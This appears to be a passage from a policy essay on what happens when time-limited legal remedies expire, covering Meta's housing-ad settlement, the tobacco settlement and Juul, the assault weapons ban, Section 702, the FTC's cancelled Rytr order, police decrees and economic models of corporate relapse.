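The system did what the settlement required. Without it, racial variance was above 10% in all 18 tests. With it, racial variance fell below 10% in every test and below 5% in 15 of them. Variance by sex was already under 5% in 15 of 18 tests without the system, so there was less to correct.

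The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the adverts run with the system on, assuming that it worked. Those adverts will naturally be close to their own average, which weakens these figures. The raw shares are more convincing because they do not depend on the estimate. Black users received 60–65% of the impressions for the hair product without the system and about 43–44% with it.

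Across all the pairs, copies of the adverts with the system on reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. Meta had in effect shifted the burden of compliance to advertisers, who got less for the same budget, and to users, fewer of whom saw the adverts.

Meta could have avoided some of this cost and still complied. The researchers also split each $20 budget equally among four small campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In most of the tests, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money. Splitting the budget equally does not guarantee equal impressions, so it is not a complete solution.

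### What the terms allowed

Imana and colleagues also found three gaps in the settlement that would each let Meta meet its targets without giving many more people a fair chance of seeing an advert for a home.

The variance measure counts impressions instead of people. If Meta showed an advert for a home once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the men and the woman would account for 100 impressions each. With an audience split evenly between men and women, the variance would be zero, although only one woman had seen the advert.

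The targets allow Meta to close a difference by levelling down, which means showing an advert to fewer people in the group that was seeing it most, without showing it to anyone else. Some evidence suggests this happened. In four of six tests with the hair-product advert, both groups saw it less often with the system on. In a fifth, one group saw it much less often, without a matching gain for the other.

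Meta could meet its 81% coverage target for race while sparing large advertisers, because coverage counts an advert with a million impressions the same as one with a thousand. The target leaves Meta free to ignore 19% of adverts and to choose which ones. To estimate the possible effect, Imana and colleagues used nearly 33,000 political adverts as a stand-in for housing adverts. The exempt 19% would account for 19% of impressions if chosen at random, but 79% if they were the adverts with the most impressions.

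Nobody has shown that Meta exempted its large advertisers, but the tests used budgets too small to detect an exemption. In 2023 the Justice Department announced that Meta's system would operate on all housing adverts (U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*), but the targets did not test for that. Imana and colleagues suggest setting separate targets for large and small adverts, which seems an easy fix.

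The settlement also covered only some kinds of discrimination. Its targets apply to sex and race, although the Fair Housing Act protects several other traits. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* describes a later extension to age, but Ebadolahi lists only race and sex.

### Did Meta keep the system?

Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have said publicly whether the system still runs. The settlement did not require Meta to keep it. The injunction and the court's power to enforce it lasted only for the settlement's term. Meta's duty to keep the information it had given the reviewer ended then too, so past compliance may become harder to check.

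Public reporting on the case dwindled before the settlement expired. The Justice Department's web page on the case lists five reviewer reports, the last from October 2024, and the department has not updated the page since January 2025. Further reports were due every four months. Meta had promised to post them on its own page, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023), but three weeks after the settlement expired, the newest entry there was from December 2023.

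The limits on targeting seem to have lasted better. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, a guide for developers updated in May 2026, still barred lookalike audiences and targeting by sex or ZIP code for housing adverts. In 2025 Meta widened the credit category to cover other financial products. Meta's help page on these categories was still up in September 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms. Neither page mentions the Variance Reduction System, but this isn't strong evidence that Meta dropped it, since pages about targeting rules might not mention delivery.

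Job and credit adverts give the best clue to what might happen without supervision. Meta voluntarily extended the system to them in 2023, without binding targets. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product advert as a job or credit advert, Black users received 55–60% of impressions, which was much closer to the result with no system than to the 43–44% for the copy labelled as housing. They tested only one advert on three audiences, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Since June 2026, Meta has also been free to decide how strictly to run the system for housing adverts.

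Meta is still subject to the Fair Housing Act, and the government's promise not to sue over these allegations during the term has also expired. The current administration seems less likely to sue over ad delivery, though. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, in which a practice is illegal because of its unequal effects, regardless of intent. Private groups can still sue, as they did in 2018.

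Outsiders could also test whether the system still works, since the method needs only an ordinary advertising account and the 36 pairs of adverts cost about $1,440 to run. If copies with and without the housing label now reached similar audiences, that would suggest Meta had turned off or loosened the system.

### Cigarettes, then Juul

The Meta settlement's end date may not explain whatever happens next. The 1998 tobacco settlement is a useful comparison because its limits and yearly payments to the states are permanent. The four largest American cigarette makers signed it with 46 states and agreed not to target young people. They also gave up billboards, cartoon characters, branded clothing and paid appearances in films.

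In June 2015 a small San Francisco company, Pax Labs, launched an e-cigarette called Juul. Its first campaign showed young models against bright colours, and its flavours included mango and crème brûlée. Massachusetts's attorney general later alleged that the company had bought advertising on the websites of Nickelodeon and Cartoon Network. In the federal National Youth Tobacco Survey, the share of high-school students who had used an e-cigarette in the past month rose from 11.7% in 2017 to 20.8% in 2018, and Juul was the most popular brand.

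The settlement did not apply, both because Pax Labs had never signed it and because the settlement defined a cigarette as a product containing tobacco, whereas Juul's liquid contained nicotine extracted from tobacco. The ban on cigarette adverts on television did not cover e-cigarettes either, and the FDA gained authority over them only in August 2016, more than a year after Juul's launch. In December 2018 Altria, whose subsidiary Philip Morris USA had signed the 1998 settlement, paid $12.8 billion for 35% of Juul.

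With vaping, companies again got teenagers addicted to nicotine, but the cancers and heart disease caused by smoke mostly did not return, because vaping exposes people to far fewer toxic chemicals. Whether the same harm came back therefore depends on which of these the 1998 tobacco settlement was meant to prevent. Smoking also continued to decline, with past-month cigarette use among high-school students falling from 15.8% in 2011 to 8.1% in 2018. The settlement held up quite well for cigarettes, though taxes and smoking bans probably deserve much of the credit for the decline.

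Officials then had to respond as the harm moved from one product to the next. In January 2020 the FDA announced a crackdown on most flavoured e-cigarettes with replaceable cartridges, the kind Juul sold, but left out disposable ones. Among high-school students who vaped, the share who mainly used disposables rose from 2.4% in 2019 to 26.5% in 2020. In 2021 Puff Bar, a leading disposable brand, said it had switched to synthetic nicotine, which fell outside the FDA's authority over products made or derived from tobacco. Congress extended that authority in 2022 to cover nicotine from any source.

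In 2022, Juul agreed to pay $438.5 million to 33 states and Puerto Rico and to stop marketing to young people. By then, many young people had switched to brands the deal did not cover. Each new rule left something out, but the effort was not futile, since vaping among high-school students had fallen to 7.8% by 2024.

### Total Information Awareness

The drafters of the tobacco settlement could hardly have foreseen Juul. When Congress banned a surveillance programme in 2003, lawmakers wrote the exception themselves.

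Total Information Awareness was a research project started in 2002 at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, under John Poindexter, a retired admiral. It aimed to search enormous collections of records, such as travel bookings, card payments and phone calls, for patterns that might reveal a terrorist plot. Many people objected that this meant searching through the private lives of Americans whom nobody suspected of anything. In early 2003 Congress restricted the project and demanded a report. The Pentagon renamed it Terrorism Information Awareness that May, but this did not satisfy the critics, and Congress cut off its funding in September.

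The ban applied to the programme by name but exempted certain tools, described in a classified annex, for analysing foreign intelligence on terrorism. Agencies could deploy these tools only for military operations abroad, or for intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against non-US citizens. Restrictions in annual spending laws normally last for one fiscal year unless their wording clearly extends them, so even the ban on the named programme may not have lasted long.

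In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two of the project's main parts had survived and moved to a research group based at the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The prototype meant to connect all the project's tools was renamed "Basketball", and Genoa II, which aimed to help analysts and officials anticipate attacks, was renamed "Topsail". The work often continued under the same contracts.

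This counts as a return in new form only with some qualifications. Congress had knowingly let some of the research continue, though few members of the public could have known what the annex covered. People had objected to the mass searching of Americans' records, and moving software from one agency to another is not in itself that harm. Evidence of such searching came in 2008, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the NSA was monitoring large volumes of domestic email records, bank transfers, card payments and travel records. The report did not establish that the agency was using DARPA's tools, and the NSA may well have built such a system anyway.

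With the Meta settlement, outsiders could at least buy adverts and see who received them. But even Ron Wyden, the senator who had led the campaign against Poindexter's project, struggled to learn what had become of it. At a hearing in February 2006, he asked whether Poindexter's programmes were continuing somewhere else. John Negroponte, the director of national intelligence, said he did not know. His deputy, Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA until the previous year, said he would like to answer in closed session.

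## Who decides whether a remedy lapses, is renewed or is cancelled early?

Congress put its ban on Total Information Awareness in an annual spending law, so the ban would probably have lapsed unless lawmakers passed it again, as with most sunset clauses. Agency orders and court decrees usually continue until their end date unless someone acts. But officials can sometimes cancel them early, and the officials in charge by then may have opposed them from the start.

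### The assault weapons ban

In September 1994 Congress banned the manufacture, transfer and possession of certain semiautomatic guns, which it called assault weapons, for ten years. A semiautomatic gun fires one bullet for each pull of the trigger and reloads itself. The law named some models and covered others with at least two military-style features, such as a folding stock and a bayonet mount. It also banned magazines (the containers that feed bullets into a gun) that held more than ten rounds.

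Manufacturers had to change very little to make a banned gun legal, according to *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, Woods and Roth, 2004), a study funded by the Justice Department. Intratec's TEC-9 was the assault weapon that criminals used most. Intratec removed only the threaded barrel and barrel shroud and sold the gun as the AB-10, for "after ban". Colt sold a version of its AR-15 rifle without the flash hider and bayonet mount. An earlier draft of the law had also banned "substantial substitutes", but legislators dropped those words while trying to win more votes for the bill.

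The limit on magazines mattered more, because many guns that were still legal could take large ones. Before the ban, guns with large magazines made up 14% to 26% of guns used in crime, compared with about 2% for assault weapons. But Congress exempted everything made before the law took effect. Americans already had about 25 million large magazines, and dealers imported another 4.7 million made before the ban between 1995 and 2000.

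Koper and his co-authors used police records from four places to see whether criminals had switched to smaller magazines. The table shows the share of guns with large magazines in the three places that had figures from before the ban.

| Place | Guns counted | Before the ban | During the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | All guns recovered by police | 13.5% (1993) | 10.3% (2002–03) |
| Baltimore | Guns from violent crimes | 14.0% (1993) | 13.7% (2002–03) |
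| Milwaukee County | Guns recovered in murder investigations | 20.9% (1991–93) | 32.4% (1995–98) |
| Anchorage | Handguns sent for testing | 26.2% (1992–93) | 22.4% (1995–2002) |

Only the first Baltimore change and the rise in Milwaukee were statistically significant. Policing may explain part of the fall in Baltimore, because officers there began looking harder for people carrying guns illegally, who tend to prefer small handguns. Milwaukee's figures stop in 1998. A later sample of 48 murder weapons suggested a fall, but nearly a quarter of those records did not give the magazine's size. The researchers did not choose the places at random, so the results may not hold for the whole country, but they found no clear drop below the old level in any of them.

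The ban was more effective against assault weapons themselves. Their share of gun crimes fell by 17% to 72% across six cities, mostly because criminals used fewer assault pistols. But in the places with data on magazines, steady or rising use of other guns with large magazines offset the decline through at least the late 1990s.

Koper and colleagues finished their evaluation in June 2004, three months before the ban was due to expire. They thought its effects were still unfolding, because the exempted stock would take years to run down, but they expected a renewal's effects to be "small at best" and perhaps too small to measure. Congress had ordered an early evaluation in the law itself, as Gersen recommends in his case for temporary legislation. But the ten-year term was too short for a measure that worked only as old magazines wore out.

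According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban* (2004), opponents argued that the banned features were largely cosmetic, that criminals seldom used these guns, and that the law was a step towards further restrictions on gun owners. The first two points were largely correct. The first also describes the loophole manufacturers used, and it could equally support a broader ban.

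In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a ten-year extension of the federal assault weapons ban to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. The bill's backers then turned against it, and the Senate rejected it 90 to 8. President George W. Bush had said he would sign a renewal, but House leaders never held a vote, and the ban expired on 13 September.

Manufacturers could then sell the original models and large magazines again. By 2017 police in Baltimore were recovering almost 50% more assault weapons with large magazines, according to a column in the Los Angeles Times (2017). The end of the ban may explain only part of this apparent return, because large magazines were already spreading before 1994. Among handguns that owners had acquired in 1993 and 1994, 38% had magazines for ten or more rounds, compared with 14% of those acquired earlier. Mass shootings drive much of the political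 argument, but they are too rare to be a good guide to the ban's effects. They account for less than 1% of about 20,000 firearm homicides a year, according to *Public Mass Shootings*, a 2024 analysis of trends with and without the ban.

### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US intelligence agencies make American communications and cloud companies hand over the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad. Here the end date limits the government, because the power expires unless Congress renews it. Congress created the power in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, so people often cite it as a temporary power that became permanent in practice.

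In 2026 Congress failed to renew the surveillance power, which was due to expire on 20 April. House leaders lost votes on a five-year renewal and on the 18-month renewal that President Trump had demanded (Michigan Public, 2026), so Congress extended the power for ten days. The House then passed a three-year renewal, which the Senate declined to take up. The Washington Times (2026) reported that some House Republicans were frustrated, but the House voted 261 to 111 for a second short extension, until 12 June. Members of both parties opposed another temporary extension, which failed (ABC News, *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*, 2026), and the power lapsed.

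The surveillance continued anyway, because a special court approves the programme once a year and the law lets collection continue until that approval runs out, even if Congress has let the power itself expire. The court gave its latest approval in March. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites a calculation by the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, that collection can go on until 17 March 2027. Companies still have to hand over data. Some lawmakers worried that companies would challenge this in court and stop cooperating in the meantime, but *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) found that advocates on all sides expected such challenges to fail.

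Officials argue that the country can't do without the power. The government says over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. In November, the attorney general, the CIA director and the director of national intelligence asked Congress to restore it, warning that delay put lives at risk in the United States and among troops abroad. Outsiders can't easily test these claims, because the briefings are secret and "relies on" could mean anything from a crucial tip to a minor detail.

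The main objection is that the FBI can search the agencies' collection for an American's messages without a warrant. The agencies had about 350,000 foreign targets in 2025, and when a target writes to someone in the United States, they collect that message too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants Congress to require a warrant, and it welcomed the lapse in *Victory! 702 has Expired!* (McKinney, 2026). On 12 November it and more than 25 other groups urged Congress not to add a renewal to the annual defence bill without a proper debate. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include it.

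Repeated deadlines have given critics some influence. The 2024 renewal made the FBI's procedures for approving searches for Americans' messages legally binding. The FBI reported 119,383 such searches in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The deadline probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the FBI had some of these procedures before Congress made them compulsory. After three renewals, critics still have not won a warrant requirement. They may have a better chance now, because supporters need a new law before March to avoid a gap or a dispute over whether the court can approve another year.

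### Rytr's cancelled order

The order against Rytr ended without action by Congress or a court. In 2024 the company's writing assistant could produce 43 kinds of text, including emails, blog posts and story plots. From April 2021 it also offered customer reviews. A subscriber typed a few keywords and chose a tone, and the software wrote up to three drafts.

The FTC objected that the drafts contained specific details unrelated to anything the user had typed, so they would almost certainly be false if the user posted them. According to the FTC's complaint, 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, and 114 more than 1,000. The proposed order barred Rytr from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews or promoted for that purpose, and would have lasted 20 years, according to the FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024). Rytr had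 stopped offering the feature by September 2024. The FTC approved the order that December by three votes to two.

The two Republican commissioners, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, dissented. Holyoak objected that the FTC had no evidence that anyone had posted any of these reviews. Her main criticism was that it had failed to weigh the service's benefits, since honest customers could find a draft useful. For example, a draft review of a dog shampoo might mention shedding and remind a customer that their own dog had been shedding more, and the customer could then correct the draft to say so. Ferguson argued that almost any tool can help someone commit fraud and that punishing its maker would discourage useful inventions.

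Consumer Reports, an advocacy group that tests products, disagreed, telling the FTC that the service's "overwhelming use case" was fraud, partly because users had few places to enter details about the product, according to MediaPost's *FTC Finalizes Settlement With AI Company Rytr*. Holyoak was right that the FTC had not shown any harm to a customer, but her account of honest drafting doesn't fit the heaviest users. Even at three drafts per request, a user with 10,000 reviews had made more than 3,300 requests, more than anyone would need to describe their own purchases.

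Ferguson became chairman in January 2025. In July the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell the FTC to review all its final orders and seek to change or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Presidents had traditionally avoided giving the FTC such direct instructions, because Congress set it up as an independent agency. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that an executive order on AI under President Biden had offered only general guidance.

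On 22 December 2025, the FTC voted 2–0 to set aside the Rytr order, one year into its 20-year term. President Trump had removed the two Democratic commissioners that March, and Holyoak had since left. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the remaining commissioners, Ferguson and Mark Meador, concluded that the original complaint had not described a violation of the law. They reasoned that an order with no underlying violation could not protect consumers and only burdened innovation. These were largely the arguments from the 2024 dissents. The commission's membership had changed since the original order, but the FTC cited no new facts about Rytr.

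The FTC issues these orders itself, so it may reopen one when facts or law have changed, or when it decides that the public interest requires doing so. By contrast, under the Supreme Court's 1992 ruling on the Boston jail, a party that wants to loosen a court decree has to convince a judge that something significant has changed.

The procedure also makes it easier to loosen an order than to tighten it. If the FTC wants to change an order, it normally has to tell the company why and give it 30 days to answer. Rytr agreed to the cancellation and waived its right to respond, so nobody with a formal role in the case had any reason to defend the order. When the FTC proposed stricter terms for Meta in 2023, Meta contested them, and the dispute was still unresolved two years later.

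Cancelling the order left Rytr free to sell its review service again. An FTC rule that took effect in October 2024 still prohibits businesses from writing, buying or selling fake reviews, including ones written by an AI system, and the agency can seek fines for knowing violations. But the rule does not cover everything the order did. Under the rule, the FTC would have to show that Rytr dealt in fake reviews, while the order banned the service regardless of what customers did with it.

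The FTC's first action under the plan was to set aside the Rytr order, according to Inside Privacy. The IAPP's analysis in July had identified the order as likely to be set aside and said that large technology companies, many of which are also under FTC orders, might ask for the same treatment. A company that wants its order set aside may now only need to persuade a majority of commissioners that the order holds back its AI products.

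### The police decrees

The Justice Department's 2025 withdrawal from police reform agreements also followed an order from the president. After police officers killed Breonna Taylor in Louisville and George Floyd in Minneapolis in 2020, the department investigated both cities' police forces and found patterns of excessive force and discrimination. Each city agreed to a consent decree in the last weeks of the Biden administration. In April 2025 President Trump told the attorney general to review all such agreements and to end or change those that unduly impeded police work.

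In May the department asked judges to dismiss both cases. It also closed investigations and withdrew its findings about six other police forces. Harmeet Dhillon, who ran its Civil Rights Division, argued that the decrees would take control of policing from local communities and cost cities a great deal of money. She also argued that they rested on weak statistics that treated racial disparities as proof of discrimination. Her predecessor, Kristen Clarke, replied that career lawyers had led the investigations and used body-camera footage and information from officers.

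Neither of the two cities' consent decrees had taken effect, because the judges had not yet approved them, though people often describe this as the end of the decrees. The timing was decisive. In 2017 a new administration also had doubts about a police decree, in Baltimore, and asked for more time. The judge refused and entered the decree, so the department could no longer back out without the court's permission. In Minneapolis the judge dismissed the case within a week of the department's request. The department had asked for a dismissal that would bar it from bringing the same claims again, so a later administration would need to build a new case on later conduct.

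Minneapolis was still under supervision, however, because it had made a separate court-enforceable agreement with Minnesota's human rights department in 2023. Louisville had no such agreement. Its mayor promised to carry out many of the reforms anyway and to hire an outside monitor. This commitment is voluntary, so a future mayor can drop it, whereas a judge could have enforced the decree it replaced.

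### Restrictions and powers

The assault weapons ban and the first 18 years of Section 702 suggest that sunset clauses end restrictions but not government powers. This may be because a power has an agency behind it, with staff who work on renewal full time. The agency can also hint at secret successes and warn about what will happen if the power lapses. The people a restriction protects are usually too scattered to organise in the same way, and the companies that lose money because of it have a strong incentive to lobby against it.

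This is partly true, but several cases don't fit. Section 702 lapsed in June. In March 2020 Congress also let Section 215 of the Patriot Act expire, which the FBI had used to obtain business records in national security investigations. Attempts to revive it failed that May after Trump threatened a veto. The FBI could still use Section 215 in investigations that had begun before the deadline, so it too ended gradually.

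An agency's support doesn't guarantee that a restriction will survive, either. The Department of Homeland Security wanted to renew a programme that required high-risk chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorists. The House voted almost unanimously to renew it in July 2023, but one senator, Rand Paul, blocked quick passage in the Senate, and the programme lapsed. By contrast, Congress four times renewed federal supervision of voting rules in places with a history of discrimination, before the Supreme Court disabled it in 2013.

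The clearest exception is a restriction on editing human embryos. Since December 2015, the annual law that funds the FDA has forbidden it to spend money on acknowledging any application for a trial that would involve an embryo with deliberate, heritable genetic changes. A trial can normally begin 30 days after the FDA receives an application unless the agency objects, so only stopping the FDA from reading applications might have let trials go ahead. The law therefore also treats each application as never received.

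The rider expires each year, and Congress has renewed it every time since then. It came closest to disappearing in May 2019, when a House subcommittee left it out of a draft spending bill. The rider also stops the FDA from considering mitochondrial replacement, which uses a donor's egg to prevent certain inherited diseases, and some scientists and families wanted that to change. But six months earlier, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had been widely condemned for announcing the birth of twins from embryos he had edited. The full committee restored the rider in June.

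The rider restricts the FDA's own work, and no agency seems to have fought for it. It has probably lasted because Congress has to pass spending laws anyway and staff usually start from the previous year's text. When Congress misses its deadline, it typically passes a stopgap that keeps the old conditions in place. Anyone who wants to remove the rider must therefore persuade a committee to take it out and then defend that choice in public, whereas supporters of the assault weapons ban had to get a bill through both chambers to renew the ban. Older riders have lasted even longer in the same way, with Congress restricting federal funding for abortion every year since 1976 and for research that destroys human embryos since 1996.

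Supporters of Section 702 have used the same route. When they ran out of time in December 2023, Congress put a four-month extension in the annual defence bill, and in November 2026 they were hoping to use that bill again. A measure's chances of renewal seem to depend more on whether lawmakers can attach it to a bill they have to pass than on whether it is a restriction or a power. This judgement is based on a handful of well-known American cases, and a systematic count might change it.

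Whether a remedy is renewed also depends on who opposes it. Gun manufacturers and gun owners had strong reasons to oppose the assault weapons ban, and they were well organised. For most of the time the embryo rider has been in force, few companies stood to make money from the trials it blocked, but that may be changing. In 2025 Preventive, a San Francisco startup, announced nearly $30 million in funding to study whether embryo editing can be made safe. If companies like it begin to lobby for trials, they will have a chance every year to get the rider removed.

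## Why does the conduct return?

Once a remedy ends, a company can return to its old conduct. Many drift back without ever deciding to, but it helps to start with a company that makes the decision based only on money. For that company, the length of the remedy matters less than the arguments over 20-year orders suggest.

### When returning pays

Suppose a harmful practice earns a company an extra π a year. Each year, the authorities catch the company with probability q and impose a penalty F. On average, the practice brings in π − qF a year.

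Companies value next year's money less than this year's. To allow for this, we multiply by a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, for each year of delay. If the company keeps the practice up indefinitely, it is worth:

(π − qF) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = (π − qF) / (1 − δ)

Starting again also costs something, because the company may have to rehire staff, rebuild software or win back customers. Call this cost R(T), since it may depend on T, the number of years the remedy lasted. Returning pays if:

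(π − qF) / (1 − δ) > R(T)

Suppose the conduct earns a company $10 million a year (π), the chance of a penalty each year is 20% (q), the penalty is $30 million (F), and the company values a dollar next year at 90 cents today (δ = 0.9). Its average gain is 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 4, or $4 million a year. All the future gains together are worth 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40, or $40 million today, so the company resumes the conduct unless restarting costs more than that.

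These numbers are invented, but two of them are close to real estimates. A discount factor of 0.9 fits a company that wants new projects to earn about 11% a year. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Firms’ Discount Rates and Investment*, collected the figures that large companies give to financial analysts and found that they demand an average of 3 percentage points more than their capital costs them, so a company that pays 8% for its capital would typically want about 11%. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, estimated that American price-fixers face at most a 13% to 17% chance of a federal indictment each year. If q is 15%, the value of returning rises from $40 million to $55 million.

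The formula assumes that a company pays its penalty and continues the practice. If the authorities permanently shut the practice down the first time they caught it, the practice's value to the company would fall to 4 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about $14 million. To get the same result with fines alone, they would have to raise the fine from $30 million to about $43 million.

### What a longer term changes

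When a remedy ends, the company can't recover the years it spent waiting, whether or not it resumes the conduct. A company leaving a 20-year order therefore faces the same $40 million as one leaving a five-year order, unless the extra time has changed the profit, the chance of detection, the penalty or the cost of restarting.

The remedy's length matters more on the day the company signs, because the company then values a gain that starts in T years at only δ^T times the same gain starting at once. The last column of the table also assumes that the company can keep the people and systems behind the practice ready for $1 million a year.

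| Length of remedy | Share of the practice's value that survives the wait | Value of returning, as of signing | Cost of staying ready, as of signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 0.53 | $21.3 million | $4.7 million |
| 10 years | 0.35 | $13.9 million | $6.5 million |
| 20 years | 0.12 | $4.9 million | $8.8 million |

If a company would find it too expensive to resume a practice after letting go of the people and systems behind it, keeping them is worth the money during a six-year or ten-year remedy but not during a 20-year one. The break-even point is about 15 years. A long remedy may therefore work by leading the company to dismantle the practice early on, but only if keeping those people and systems costs extra. Purdue's sales representatives and Live Nation's ticketing business were part of the companies' lawful trade, so keeping them cost nothing extra.

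The calculation leaves out a lot, including corporate culture. *Serial Collusion in Context* (Levenstein, Marvão and Suslow, 2015) describes companies whose leaders expected managers to fix prices, and managers who learned to do it in one division and took the habit to another. A company like that may return to the practice even if it loses money by doing so, while another may avoid a profitable practice to protect its reputation. New managers may not know how the old practice worked, or may want nothing to do with it. The law may also have changed during the remedy's term, either banning the practice for all companies or making it legal.

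The people who decide whether to break the law may also have different interests from the company. Connor and Lande (2019), in *Does Crime Pay?*, imagine the head of a struggling division who is close to losing the job and feels much cleverer than the price-fixers in prison. That manager might well fix prices even if the company would lose money on average.

### The incentive is still there

Most time-limited remedies restrict a company's conduct without changing its incentives. Live Nation, for example, still had a motive to favour Ticketmaster because it still owned it. In the calculation, π, q and F are the same after the remedy as before it, so if the practice was profitable before, it will be profitable again.

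A penalty removes the incentive entirely only if it is at least π / q, which is $50 million in the example. The economist Gary Becker developed this approach to punishment, and Connor and Lande apply it to price-fixing cartels. They set the right penalty at the harm to customers divided by the chance that the authorities detect and convict the cartel. If a cartel overcharges its customers by $100 million and has a 25% to 30% chance of detection, with conviction then certain, its penalties should total about $333 million to $400 million.

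Connor and Lande then added up the penalties that 75 cartels had faced in the United States. They counted fines and payments to customers who sued, and valued each year that an executive spent in prison at $6 million. The total averaged only 9% to 21% of the right penalty, depending on how they averaged the overcharges. They estimated that just two of the 75 cartels faced a large enough penalty. If the penalty in our example were a fifth of the $50 million needed, returning would be worth $80 million.

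Their estimate depends heavily on the chance of detection, and the evidence on that conflicts. Connor and Lande cite estimates that the authorities detect 10% to 30% of hidden cartels. But if a cartel faced a 15% chance of indictment each year, as Bryant and Eckard's work suggests, it would have a 62% chance of being indicted within six years. Bryant and Eckard based their figure on cases that prosecutors had brought and present it as an upper limit, so the true figure is probably lower. Connor and Lande also leave out legal costs and damage to reputation, which they think are small, though they concede that they can't prove it.

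Fewer companies seem to relapse than the number of repeat fines suggests. Between 1998 and 2014, the European Commission fined 510 firms for joining cartels, 89 of them more than once, according to FREE Policy Briefs (2016). Only ten of the 89 had started a new cartel after the Commission investigated them for another, and only five after it fined them. The rest of the 89 had evidently joined their other cartels before the first investigation, and the Commission punished them one cartel at a time.

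Five out of 510 is about 1%. The true figure must be higher, because the count misses cartels the Commission hasn't found, and firms it fined near 2014 had little time to relapse. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that something outside the calculation restrains many companies, or that they find other ways to keep prices up. Levenstein and colleagues point out that former cartel members can merge, or stop competing hard without discussing it.

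### The ban names a form and misses the effect

If a remedy bans only one way of causing a harm, the company can switch to a lawful substitute without waiting for the remedy to end. The substitute carries no penalty, so one that earned only $6 million a year would be worth 6 / 0.1 = $60 million, more than the illegal original. The company only has to pay for the redesign, which was minor for the maker of the TEC-9 pistol.

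Drafters can define what they want to stop narrowly or broadly. Congress defunded Total Information Awareness by name, the 2019 Facebook settlement restricted a method, and Meta's 2022 settlement limited an effect, the skew in who saw housing adverts. A ban on an effect is much harder to design around than a ban on a named program or a method.

Drafters still have good reasons to ban forms. Everyone can tell whether a gun has a bayonet mount. American federal courts also have to describe in reasonable detail what an injunction forbids, so an order to "stop harming customers" would probably be unenforceable. Price-fixing law, for example, forbids competitors to agree on prices but doesn't forbid high prices, because a court enforcing that ban would have to work out the right price for every product. As a result, Levenstein and colleagues note, firms that can keep prices high without talking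 to each other escape the law while doing the same damage.

Enforcing a ban on an effect requires a way to measure it, and the company can then design its system to meet the measure without ending the effect. Meta's targets made that possible. Someone also has to keep collecting the data, which is harder once supervision ends. Anyone can easily see that a product is back on sale, but outsiders had to run dozens of adverts to measure what Meta's system did.

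One compromise is to ban a specific form of the conduct and add a clause covering anything similar, as many FTC orders do and as an early draft of the assault weapons ban did. These clauses close the obvious loopholes, but they leave a court to decide what counts as similar, and companies can reasonably object that they won't know in advance what is banned.

### Preservation through transformation

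A harm can also change form without anyone looking for a loophole. Siegel (1996), in *The Rule of Love*, traced how American law treated husbands who beat their wives. English common law, which the United States inherited, let a husband physically punish his wife, within limits. Women's rights campaigners attacked this in the 19th century, and by the 1870s no American judge recognised the right.

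Yet husbands often escaped prosecution. New statutes gave married women the right to sue, but many judges refused to let them sue their husbands for assault. These judges first relied on the old doctrine that a married couple were one person in law. As that doctrine lost support, they said instead that courts should protect the privacy and harmony of the home.

Siegel calls this "preservation through transformation". When critics discredit a system of privilege, lawmakers give up part of it and defend the rest with new rules and new reasons. Racial segregation, which followed slavery, is another of her examples. In 1896 the Supreme Court defended it partly by arguing that social equality had to come from voluntary choices. Siegel extended the argument to modern constitutional law in 1997.

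She accepts that the judges may have sincerely believed in marital privacy, and she does not claim that history must always follow this pattern. She also thinks wives were better off than before, at least in dignity and perhaps materially. She is pessimistic mostly about the next reform. Few people would still defend a husband's right to beat his wife, but privacy sounded reasonable, so the remaining injustice was harder to attack. A company that replaces a notorious practice with a respectable-looking one may gain the same protection, whether or not it planned to.

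The main criticism of Siegel concerns her history. Katz (2015), in *Judicial Patriarchy and Domestic Violence*, does not dispute her theory but calls the evidence for it "partial and misleading". Katz studied a ten-year period in the early 20th century, using hundreds of sources that scholars of domestic violence had not cited before. Katz found that judges regularly fined and imprisoned men for beating their wives, and that newspapers approved. Some legislatures considered whipping the offenders, which President Theodore Roosevelt endorsed in 1904. Katz argues that Siegel relied too much on wives' lawsuits for damages and never showed that the privacy argument had spread from those cases to criminal trials.

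This is a serious objection to Siegel's claim that the law was lenient for a century, but it does less damage to her theory. In Katz's account, judges protected wives who seemed weak and dependent, ridiculed husbands whose wives beat them, and disliked damages suits for giving wives too much power. Male authority seems to have survived under new rules, though with harsher punishments for violent men than Siegel described.

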